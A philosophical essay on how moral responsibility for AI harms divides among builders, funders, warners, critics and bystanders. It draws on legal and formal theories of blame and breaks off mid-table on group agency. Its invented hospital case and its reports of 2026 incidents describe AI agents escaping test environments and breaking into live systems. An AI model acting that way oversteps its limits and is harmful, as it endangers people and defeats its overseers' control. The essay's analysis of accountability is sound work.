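# Moral Responsibility for AI Outcomes: How It Divides Among Builders, Funders, Warners, Critics and Bystanders

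## What moral responsibility is, and who is involved in AI outcomes

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an act or outcome that makes it fair to praise or blame the person for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts that philosophers long discussed the subject mainly as part of the debate about free will. Many of their stock examples have one wrongdoer and one victim, but serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence would rarely fit that pattern. Companies build these systems with other people's money, researchers warn about them in public, commentators laugh at the warnings, and most people look on. If such a system kills people, how should the blame divide among everyone who had a part in it, and who has to repair the damage or prevent the next case?

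### Five roles and a hospital

Five roles cover most of the people involved. A builder is a company, leader or employee who develops advanced AI. A funder is anyone who supplies money to a builder, from a founding donor to a holder of public shares. A warner says publicly that the technology may do grave harm. A ridiculing critic answers such warnings with mockery rather than argument. A bystander does none of these things but might have been able to help prevent the harm. One person can fill several roles. An executive who tells a parliament that AI could kill people and then returns to training the next model is both a builder and a warner.

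An invented case illustrates the roles. Lab A, Lab B and Lab C compete to build AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Lab A tests its newest agent's hacking skills in a simulated computer network that is supposed to be sealed off. The test team has skipped a check of the outside connections to stay on schedule, and one of them is open. The agent gets onto the internet, mistakes a hospital group's real servers for part of the exercise, and disables them. Nine hospitals lose their patient records and drug-dispensing systems for thirty-one hours, and four patients die who would probably have lived. Lab C did the check. Lab B skipped it in the same month as Lab A and also had an open connection, but its agent never tried it.

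The others involved are less directly connected to the outage. A donor gave Lab A ten million dollars eight years earlier, when it was a small research charity. A retired teacher owns forty shares in the lab. A year before the outage, a university researcher published an article warning that agents under test would sooner or later get into live systems, and a newspaper columnist made fun of her for it. Millions of people use Lab A's products. Those who pay for a subscription are partly funders, while those on the free version are closer to bystanders. The national legislature had a bill before it that would have required outside inspection of test environments, but let it lapse.

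In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests that had live internet access after a misunderstanding with a contractor (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

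### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Suppose a newspaper reports that Lab A is responsible for the outage. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsible", taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The newspaper's claim could be true in some of these senses and false in others.

It could mean that Lab A caused the outage. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The open connection, the agent's skill and the weak defences of the hospital's servers form such a set. Without the open connection, the other conditions would not have sufficed, so whoever left it open was a cause. The test does not rank causes by importance, so many people can qualify. The agent does, and so does the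 donor if Lab A would have closed in its second year without the ten million dollars. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause things and have tasks. But they hold that it cannot be blamed, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and that it cannot be legally liable, because no legal system treats it as a person.

Deserving blame for a harm takes more than causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person may deserve no blame for the explosion.

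In a third sense, to be responsible is to be legally liable, which means owing compensation or facing some other legal sanction. A liable party has usually helped cause the outcome, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to it, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Liability does not always require fault either. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes strict liability for AI developers whose systems cause public harm, so they would be liable however careful they had been. Lab A could therefore owe the hospitals money even if all its employees had a good excuse.

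Finally, a responsibility can be a duty to do something, as when people say that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one. Unlike blame for past actions, this kind of responsibility concerns what someone should do next. Although Lab C did nothing wrong, it may still have a duty to send its engineers if they could restore the hospital servers fastest.

### When someone deserves blame

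Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person acted freely enough, and the knowledge condition requires that they were suitably aware of what they were doing.

On one common reading, a person has control over an act only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a story about a man, Jones, who decides on his own to do something. Unknown to Jones, a second man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems responsible, because he did it for his own reasons. The case remains disputed, but it gives a reason to doubt that "it was going to happen anyway" is a complete answer to blame.

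For the knowledge condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) works through the case of John, who presses a wall button and so starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. Whether John deserves blame seems to depend on four things he might or might not have been aware of:

- what he was doing (he may have thought the button was a light switch)
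- what made it wrong
- what might follow from it
- what else he could have done

Philosophers disagree about how specific the third item must be. Some think John must have believed that Mary in particular might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. This matters for AI because nobody at Lab A foresaw an outage at these nine hospitals, but several people there may well have believed that an agent might one day get out and damage something. The broader view looks right, since a man who fires into a crowd is still to blame even if he didn't know whom he would hit.

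The awareness needed for moral responsibility can also fall short of knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man named Dorfman who puts arsenic in his wife's tea, having bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman believes the powder is poison but doesn't *know* it, because he has no good grounds for the belief, yet he is as much to blame as if he did. By the same reasoning, a builder who believes its agent could kill people is no less to blame because no one has proved it.

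### Justification, excuse and the four grades of culpability

Someone accused of causing harm can offer a justification, arguing that the act was right, or an excuse, conceding that the act was wrong but denying that they are fully to blame. John has a justification if he started the treadmill to throw Mary clear of a bullet, and an excuse if he thought the button was a light switch. Lab A would have a justification if it had shut down the hospital's servers on purpose because it saw a worse attack spreading towards the intensive-care machines. It would have an excuse if a contractor had given the test team a forged certificate that the network was sealed. Judging the justification would require evidence about what was at stake, while judging the excuse would require evidence about what the team knew and could control.

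Culpability is how much blame a person deserves, given what they knew and could control. The best-known scale for it comes from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute published by the American Law Institute in 1962. The scale has four levels, and causing the same outage could put a person at any of them.

| Grade | State of mind | The outage at that grade |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the harm, as an end or as a means | An engineer with a grudge against the hospital group points the agent at its servers |
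| Knowledge | The person does not want the harm but is practically certain that it will follow | A manager sees that the agent is about to shut down a real hospital's servers and lets the test run on to collect the data |
| Recklessness | The person knowingly takes a substantial risk without adequate justification | The test leader knows that the network may be open and starts the test anyway to keep to the schedule |
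| Negligence | The person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The test leader assumes that a colleague has checked the connections and never asks |

The facts of the hospital case fit recklessness or negligence, depending on what went through the team's heads when it skipped the check.

Negligence is the contested grade of blame, because a negligent person did not see the risk and so seems to fail the knowledge condition. The usual reply is that the person is to blame for an earlier act that caused the ignorance. John, for example, should have read the sign above the button. Holly Smith calls this kind of failure a "benighting act". Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John deserves blame for ignoring the sign only if he knew at the time that ignoring it was wrong. If he did not, the blame must come from a still earlier act, and so on back to an act he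 knew was wrong. Often there may be no such act, in which case much ordinary blame for carelessness would be a mistake.

Critics respond with the example of a babysitter who forgets that an infant has an allergy and feeds it the wrong food. Most of us would blame the babysitter, even though the allergy never came to mind. Critics add that if blame required conscious awareness of the risk, people could avoid blame by deliberately not thinking about it. This second point matters a lot for companies, because they decide how much testing to do and therefore how much they will find out.

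### Too many contributors, or nobody in control

So far the test team has stood in for everyone involved. In a real company, dozens of people would have influenced the test, including whoever set the schedule, whoever wrote the checklist, and whoever approved the budget for one security engineer when the team had asked for three. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that when many officials contribute in many ways to a government decision, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility is. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission contributed to the result, and whether they acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

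Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, discusses the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an oil rig exploded, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. There may be no individual who caused "the environmental harm", but if we describe the outcome more narrowly, as a failure to take the usual safety precautions while drilling, we can identify specific people. Thompson also argues that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure, because crews skip procedures often enough that any competent executive plans for it. The same would hold for Lab A's managers and their skipped check.

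Even so, Thompson concedes that after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the size of the disaster still exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. A further question is whether a group agent (an organisation with its own procedures for forming judgements and acting on them) can bear the blame for that excess. Another is whether anyone can measure blame in shares at all.

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher of technology, described a different difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Ordinarily, he argues, a machine's maker hands control to its operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the maker answers for them if it does not. A machine that learns while in use breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, an office lift that adapts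 to the traffic in its building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and money is lost. The operator gave no faulty command, and the maker could not have predicted what the lift would do. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and calls the result a responsibility gap.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether perfect records would help an investigator. They would help with the problem of many hands, because each contributor had some control and some knowledge, and the records would show how much. They would not help with a true responsibility gap, because no one could have foreseen or controlled what the machine did. The two problems can also occur together. Krook describes AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms to run errands whose purpose the people do not know,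 which adds people to a chain that already includes an unpredictable machine.

Several philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists five works that challenge it, including one by Christian List, who thinks an AI system might itself be able to bear responsibility, as an organisation can. Matthias gives a less drastic reply in a footnote to his own paper, where he allows that the lift's maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a side issue, but for advanced AI it looks like the main one. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that Lab A's agent would pick this hospital group, but people had complete control over the decision to run an agent trained to break into networks, behind a barrier they had not checked, knowing that they could not predict its moves.

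### Luck, and blame before any harm

Lab B made the same decision as Lab A, but nobody died. Most people would blame Lab A far more, although the only difference was what the software happened to do. Philosophers have called this moral luck since Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel wrote about it in the 1970s. How much a person is to blame seems to depend on things outside their control, contrary to the control condition.

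Zimmerman responds that even foreseen consequences add nothing to the blame a person incurs by deciding to do wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Dorfman's case gives this view some support. If the chemist had cheated him and sold him sugar, his wife would have lived, but it is hard to see why Dorfman should get any credit for that. Those who disagree can point to the criminal law, which often punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, and to the special horror people feel at having killed someone.

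Both sides can blame Lab B for something. Suppose that skipping the check carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fatal outage. Of a hundred labs that skip it, about one will kill patients, though it made the same decision as the other ninety-nine. To save time, each lab exposed strangers to a danger they had not agreed to. That wrong was complete when the test began, just as a drunk driver has done wrong before hitting anyone. People deserve blame for taking a risk if it is substantial, lacks an adequate justification, and they knew of it or should have. Creating some risk is not enough, since sober drivers endanger people too.

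Compensation works differently, because it is owed only for a loss. Lab B's skipped check caused the hospitals no loss, so Lab B owes them no compensation, but it still has a duty to carry out the check before the next test.

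## Whether responsibility is a fixed amount to be shared out

Anyone who asks how to divide the blame for the hospital outage seems to assume that the amount is fixed, like a restaurant bill. On that assumption, ten people who contributed equally to the four deaths would each carry a tenth of the blame, and discovering an eleventh would reduce the blame on the other ten. The rival view is that each of the ten may be fully to blame, however many others there are. The choice matters for AI because so many people contribute to it that dividing the blame equally would leave each of them with very little.

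### The bucket and the pie

The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the idea of a fixed amount in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), while discussing people who persuade others to do wrong. Some think that a persuader bears no responsibility for what follows, because the other person could have refused. Nozick guessed that they assume each act carries a fixed amount of responsibility, measured by the punishment for it. On this reasoning, the person who acted chose freely and so deserves the full punishment, which leaves no responsibility for the persuader. Nozick replied that if two people murder a third, each may get the same sentence as someone who murdered alone. Responsibility, he wrote, "is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". Similarly, the lab's choice to run the test doesn't clear a donor to Lab A of blame, though the donor may have another,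 good defence.

Michael Zimmerman made a similar point in his 1985 essay "Sharing Responsibility". He denied that each person's responsibility ever shrinks as the number of people grows, although the word "sharing" suggests that it does. A gunshot kills only if many other conditions hold, such as that no wall is in the way and the victim isn't wearing a bulletproof vest. If the victim dies only because a second gunman also fires, the second shot is one more such condition. Zimmerman saw no reason why it should reduce the first gunman's responsibility just because it is a person's act.

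The philosopher Alex Kaiserman named this mistake the "pie fallacy", but he thinks Zimmerman went a little too far. He compares three killings. In the first, an assassin shoots a man dead. In the second, two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the man. In the third, two assassins again fire at the same moment, but the man is hardy enough that it takes both bullets to kill him, though neither assassin knows this.

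Kaiserman holds that an assassin whose bullet was enough by itself to kill the victim is just as responsible with a partner as without one. This must be right, because otherwise a murderer could halve his guilt by bringing an accomplice. If the victim is hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him, Kaiserman thinks each assassin is somewhat less responsible for the death, because each shot was only part of its cause. This reduction doesn't depend on the partner's guilt, because it would be the same if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off on its own. Kaiserman also allows that the assassin in this case may deserve as much *blame* as one who killed alone, since he aimed to kill and thought his bullet would do it.

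As the gun on the shelf suggests, we can test any claim that other people's involvement lowers someone's blame by replacing those people with accidents or weather and seeing whether the blame changes. The retired teacher with forty shares in Lab A deserves little blame for the outage, if any. If the rest of Lab A's money had come from an oil well, her shares would have mattered just as little, and she would have known just as little about the test. Her blame is small because she contributed and knew so little, not because thousands of others own shares too. The leader of the test team would also be just as much to blame after the replacement, since he would still have started an unchecked test. The dilution view is right only in that people in large enterprises often do less, know less and control less than people who act alone.

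Another person's later free choice need not reduce blame either. In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, expecting an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge, and Omar does. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, also with an 80% chance of success. He argues that Stringer is fully blameworthy in both cases, and that Omar is fully blameworthy in the first. By "fully", Blomberg means without excuse and in proportion to the harm the person intended and foresaw. Anglo-American criminal law is more lenient to Stringer when Omar does the killing, because Omar's free choice means that Stringer did not legally cause the death.

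Blomberg's argument depends on Stringer's intention. He thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong can also be to blame for it, but not fully. Most builders and funders of AI don't want anyone to get hurt, so any blame they bear for what others do with their help would normally be partial.

### Compensation has to add up

Suppose the outage cost the hospital group $60 million. Blame has no fixed total, since one person's blame does not reduce another's, so ten people may each be fully to blame for the outage. But the group cannot collect $60 million from each of them, because compensation is limited to the size of the loss.

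*Responsibility and Blame*, a computer science paper by Chockler and Halpern on measuring each person's part in an outcome, describes how American law treats harm that has more than one cause. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at Ned's $100 bottle. The rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. Under a standard legal principle, neither child is less responsible just because the other was also a cause. If Billy is broke, joint and several liability lets Ned recover the whole $100 from Suzy, but he can't collect $100 from each child.

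So even where the payments must add up to a fixed total, the law can start by treating each wrongdoer as owing the whole amount and let them divide it among themselves, which protects victims. If several companies had caused the hospital outage together and one went bankrupt, the others would have to cover its share, and the patients' families would not lose any compensation.

### Measuring how decisive an act was

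Chockler and Halpern start from the ordinary test of a cause, that the outcome would not have happened without the act. No single vote passes this test in an election that ends 11–0, yet the votes plainly caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore look for the smallest number of other changes, k, that would have made the act decisive. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the act was not a cause at all.

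In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the score 6–5, before one person's vote decided the result. So k is 5 and each voter gets 1/6. If the actual score is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter gets 1. The losing voters get 0.

The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose three labs release systems at the same time, and any one of the systems would have been enough to cause a disaster. One lab's release becomes decisive only if the other two labs don't release their systems, so k is 2 and each lab gets 1/3. If the disaster instead required a lab, a chip supplier and a funder, each was decisive and gets 1. If three labs were each sufficient but all bought from one supplier whom none could replace, the supplier gets 1 and each lab gets 1/3.

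| Case | Changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 for each of eleven voters | about 1.8 |
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 for each of six voters | 6 |
| Three labs, each sufficient | 2 | 1/3 for each lab | 1 |
| Lab, supplier and funder, all necessary | 0 | 1 for each | 3 |
| Three sufficient labs with one indispensable supplier | 2 for a lab, 0 for the supplier | 1/3 for each lab, 1 for the supplier | 2 |

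The totals run from 1 to 6, so these numbers are not shares of a fixed whole and are unsuitable for dividing a bill. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is better for that. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order, and the shares always sum to the whole. In the last case in the table, the supplier's share would be 3/4 and each lab's 1/12.

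Degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame. This is the average of an agent's degrees of responsibility in the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability the agent gave each situation. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

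Lab A and Lab B, which both skipped the check, are like two of those marksmen. Suppose each thought there was a one-in-a-hundred chance that starting its test would cause a fatal outage. Each then has a degree of blame of 1/100, although Lab A's degree of responsibility turned out to be 1 and Lab B's 0. On this definition, luck affects responsibility but not blame, which is close to Zimmerman's view of moral luck.

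A lab's degree of blame also depends on what it believes about its competitors. Suppose a lab is about to release a system that will certainly cause a disaster. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that two rivals will release equally harmful systems and a 20% chance that neither will, its degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.47. If it were sure that neither would, its degree of blame would be 1. A lab could therefore lower its degree of blame by assuming that its rivals will release harmful systems, or reduce it to zero by persuading itself that its own system is safe.

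Chockler and Halpern partly answer this by letting the calculation use the beliefs an agent *should* have had. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug can kill patients with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of 0 by his own beliefs, but a high one by the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. This expresses negligence as a number, but someone still has to judge what a reasonable lab would have believed, which is the hard part.

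### What the measure leaves out

Chockler and Halpern's definitions deliberately ignore intentions and alternatives. They say that President Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he did wrong also requires asking what else he could have done and what would have followed. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

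The measure is also poor at distinguishing large contributions from small ones. In another of the paper's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch collapses because it can hold only 999 pounds. The paper gives each person a score of 1/2, which looks like a slip, since both loads were necessary and its definition therefore gives each person a 1. Either way the scores are equal, though most people would want to put more blame on the person who dumped 900 pounds.

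They propose to fix this by giving each act a weight. An act's score is then its own weight divided by the combined weight of that act and the others that would have to change. This works for a porch that can bear only 99 pounds, where either load alone would have broken it, and the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. On the original porch, no other act has to change, so both scores are still 1. Two donors who gave a lab $90 million and $10 million would likewise get equal scores if the lab had needed every dollar.

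Responsibility scores also depend heavily on how the modeller describes the case. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters on the winning side of an election, one with 1,000 votes and the other with a single vote. If the model allows the first voter to split the 1,000 votes evenly, the single vote could break the tie, so it is one change away from being decisive and scores 1/2. If the model doesn't allow a split, the single vote can never decide the outcome and scores 0, even though the facts of the election are the same.

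The assassin cases pose the most serious problem for using Chockler and Halpern's measure to judge blame. The measure gives each assassin 1/2 when either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and 1 when it took both. Kaiserman ranks the two cases the other way around and accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy. The 1/2 is fine as a measure of how decisive each shot was, but it can't be right as a measure of guilt. Neither can the 1/3 given to each of the three labs, because each lab released something that was enough to cause a disaster, and what the other two did doesn't make that only a third as bad.

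Probabilities below 1 cause a similar problem. Stringer's degree of blame would be 0.8 whether he fires the gun or sets Omar on Mouzone, but hardly anyone would reduce a murderer's guilt by a fifth because he might have missed. Similarly, a degree of 1/100 doesn't mean that Lab A's test leader deserves a hundredth of the anger due to someone who was certain to kill. The anger someone deserves also depends on the size of the possible harm and the reason for running the risk.

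### Outcomes for which nobody meets the test

If the total blame for an outcome can exceed one full share, it might also be zero. Philosophers call it a responsibility void when people together produce an outcome for which no one can be held responsible. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) distinguishes this moral problem from a purely causal one, in which a group caused an outcome but no member individually counts as a cause. Because blame requires more than causation, a void can exist even when the causes are clear.

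Whether a void exists depends on the test for responsibility. The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and several co-authors hold a person responsible for a harm only if, at some point, that person had a way to prevent it no matter what anyone else did. This test is a demanding version of the "could have done otherwise" principle that Frankfurt attacked.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) apply the test to two factories on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant kills the fish. Suppose both factories dump all the pollutant they have and the fish die.

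- If factory A had 20 kg and factory B had 10 kg, only A is responsible, because A could have saved the fish by holding back and B could not.
- If each had 10 kg, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish.
- If each had 20 kg and they decided at the same time, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the fish alone.

The last result is hard to accept. Two labs that each release a system capable of causing a disaster would both escape, and each would escape because of the other's wrongdoing. (The replaceability defence, the claim that one's act makes no difference because someone else would have done it, relies on cases like this.)

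Making the factories decide in turn helps a little. If A goes first and holds back, B can save the fish and is responsible if it dumps. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and again nobody is responsible for their deaths. Jiang and Naumov hold A responsible for this lack of a responsible party, because by holding back it could have ensured that someone would be to blame if the fish died. They call this second-order responsibility. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is at fault, but if the chair never assigned it, the chair is at fault for there being no reviewer to blame.

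With more agents, the search may have to go further, to someone responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the gap, and so on. Jiang and Naumov proved that if n agents each act once, in order, and know all the earlier moves, the search always finds someone by the nth step. Investigators can then always name someone, but the grounds for blame are odd. Factory A did wrong by poisoning the river, and the fact that it also left nobody to hold responsible seems a minor part of that wrong.

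*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, since the other two would have outvoted them, so by the strict test nobody is responsible. Yet most people would say that all three are. In "Voids or Fragmentation", the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees instead ask whether each person took the action most effective in preventing the harm. None of the voters did, so all three are responsible. Chockler and Halpern's measure also assigns responsibility to all three, giving each voter 1/2 because one other vote would have had to change for theirs to be decisive.

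This test is the better guide for the two labs with dangerous systems. Each lab could have withheld its system, which was the most it could do through its own release decision to prevent the disaster, but neither did.

### When gaps and overlaps are unavoidable

Even so, the strict test is useful to people who design decision procedures, because it identifies who had the power to stop an outcome. Designers face two opposite problems. One is a gap, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome. The other is what these authors call diffusion, in which more than one person is responsible and each can blame the others.

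*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, it passes through a point at which one agent alone could have secured either a yes or a no. The launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles is not an elected dictatorship. The president must give the order, and then two officers must turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. All three are responsible if the missiles fly, since any of them could have prevented it. But if the country is under attack and the missiles do not fly, nobody is responsible, since none of the three could have guaranteed a launch.

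The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, counts gaps on both sides, and assumes that everyone knows all the earlier moves. Each assumption matters for AI. A company that cares only about harm from releasing a system, and not about harm from withholding it, can avoid gaps by giving someone a veto, without needing a dictator. AI labs also hide a good deal from one another, and when agents lack information, gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. Naumov and Tao point out that a person who draws the wrong straw can hardly be to blame if he couldn't tell the straws apart.

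They also give the example of a dean who may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. By the strict test, no committee member is ever responsible, but the dean always is, because she could have settled the matter either way. A chief executive who sends a release decision to a safety committee stays responsible for the same reason.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves a similar theorem about diffusion. Two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator, and more than two can avoid it only through an elected dictatorship. The theorem assumes that the agents act in turn and with full knowledge. A majority vote by paper ballot falls outside the theorem and avoids diffusion without a dictator, but it does so by often leaving nobody responsible.

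Braham and van Hees had reached a comparable result for a special kind of group decision. Three reviewers might judge an AI system on hacking, biological weapons and deception, and each might think it fails on a different one of the three. The system then passes each count by two votes to one and is released, though every reviewer thought it unfit. Braham and van Hees proved that, in settings like this, a procedure with no voids must either be a dictatorship or allow "fragmentation", where different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

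Despite these theorems, Jiang and Naumov found in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) that many non-trivial procedures avoid both problems when the only question is who is responsible for a harm. In one example, a dance team faces disqualification unless its one woman, Ann, wears the same colour as one of its two men. If all three choose at once, nobody can guarantee success. If the men choose first and Ann last, she alone can always prevent the disqualification, so she alone is responsible if it happens. Jiang and Naumov also showed that checking whether a large procedure has these properties belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists know no efficient method.

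Mohsen and Naumov go further and treat overlapping responsibility as a goal. In their example, there are three lakes, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads of pollutant. Each of six factories must dump one load into one of the two lakes near it. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can guarantee that the fish survive by putting one of its loads in each lake, so if the fish in a lake die, both agents could have prevented it and both are responsible. If one agent is faulty or hostile, the other can still save the fish. Mohsen and Naumov proved that if some division of control makes at least k agents responsible for every harm, then dividing control among just k agents can do the same, and that a computer can find such a division efficiently.

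For a lab, this would mean that two teams could each stop a dangerous test, and both would be to blame if neither did. Jiang and Naumov worry that such overlap leads to a "circle of blame", and they have a point, since people do leave things to others. But that is a reason to tell both teams in advance that each will be held fully responsible for a failure.

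## When a company, an industry or a public can be blamed as a group

Two teams at a lab can each be fully to blame for the same failure, and blaming them does not rule out blaming the lab itself. People already talk as if groups could be guilty. After the hospital outage, some would blame Lab A, others "the AI industry", and others would say that we all let it happen. Lab A has a board, a budget and written policies. The industry, in this example, is three rival labs with no common management, and the public is millions of people, most of whom have never met. A theory that explains how Lab A can be blamed may therefore not explain how the industry or the public can be.

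### The objection that only persons can be guilty

The philosopher H. D. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, called group responsibility a "barbarous notion". He held that nobody can be morally responsible for what someone else does, and thought hardly anything in ethics was more certain. He argued that if guilt were literally shared, we would all be implicated in one another's acts, and nobody could be morally better or worse than anybody else.

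Lewis's main example is a burglary. A habitual thief carries it out with a reluctant novice. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim supplies the information, someone else covers the escape, and a receiver sells the goods. Lewis denies that they share responsibility for a single crime: "It is not one crime that we have but many." In his view, each person is guilty in proportion to their own part, and the acquaintance, whom the law may never punish, could be the worst of them.

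Lewis knew that we often punish groups. A teacher who can't find the culprit may punish the whole class to deter the culprit or to get the other pupils to deal with him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a similar proposal by D. J. Levinson to sanction all members of a group so that they would identify the guilty ones. Lewis saw punishing the class as a practical measure that doesn't make the innocent pupils guilty. Similarly, a prime minister who "takes the blame" for a colleague accepts the consequences but not the guilt, unless he encouraged or condoned what the colleague did. A court could therefore fine Lab A, and its chief executive could take full responsibility on television, without changing who was guilty of what.

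On this view, "Lab A is to blame" is shorthand for several people's separate wrongs, such as setting the schedule, refusing to pay for more security engineers, and starting the test. "The industry is to blame" is shorthand for a longer list. As for the public, Lewis discusses a poor woman who steals a loaf to feed her children. Society is not guilty of the theft, because society is an abstraction, but particular people may be guilty of leaving her in need, in proportion to what each could have done about it. He said the same about German war guilt, which Karl Jaspers and Hannah Arendt also wrote about in those years. We should ask what anyone could have expected of an average citizen in that situation.

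Lewis is right that membership alone makes nobody guilty. But his argument about shared guilt works only against the idea that one person's guilt spreads to another. Someone can think that Lab A and its test leader are both guilty without thinking that guilt spread from one to the other. Lewis also held that people are guilty only of conduct they themselves thought wrong. That would clear a builder who took reckless risks while sincerely believing this was right, which is hard to accept.

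A later article in the same journal, also called *Collective Responsibility*, disputes the claim that blaming a group is always shorthand for blaming particular members. Very often, people who blame a group can't name the members they have in mind, and a list of names wouldn't mean the same thing anyway. In other cases the group's name may just be shorthand, as when a schoolmaster says that the Third Form gave him grey hair and means Johnny, Mike and Charlie. This point about language doesn't settle whether groups can really be guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, sceptics in the tradition of Lewis and the sociologist Max Weber claim that groups cannot form intentions and cannot be morally blameworthy. Anyone who wants to blame Lab A itself has to answer both claims.

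### How a company can have a judgement of its own

In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), the American philosopher Peter French gave an influential account of when a company can be blamed as a group. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure made up of two kinds of rules. Organisational rules settle who has authority over what. Policy and procedure rules let people recognise a decision as the company's own. If Lab A's managers approve a test schedule under both kinds of rules, the schedule is Lab A's decision and not just theirs. If an engineer with a grudge secretly directs the agent to attack a hospital, he acts outside these rules, so the attack is his alone.

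French called organisations of this kind conglomerates and contrasted them with aggregates, mere collections of people. A conglomerate is more than its current members, so Lab A could still be Lab A after all today's staff had left. He thought only conglomerates could bear collective responsibility.

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the idea further in their book *Group Agency* (2011). List explains in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that an agent is anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its goals in light of those representations. Economists already describe firms this way. An agent is a fit target for blame only if it can also judge what is right and wrong and be guided by that judgement, has access to the relevant information, and has control over its choices. List sees no reason why a suitably organised company could not meet all these conditions.

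A voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows that a company's "judgement" can't always be just what most of its members think, contrary to what a sceptic might say. Suppose that after the outage, Lab A's three directors have to decide whether to resume testing. The lab's policy is to resume if and only if the network is sealed and staff can stop an agent within a minute.

| | Is the network sealed? | Can staff stop an agent within a minute? | Should testing resume? |
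|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

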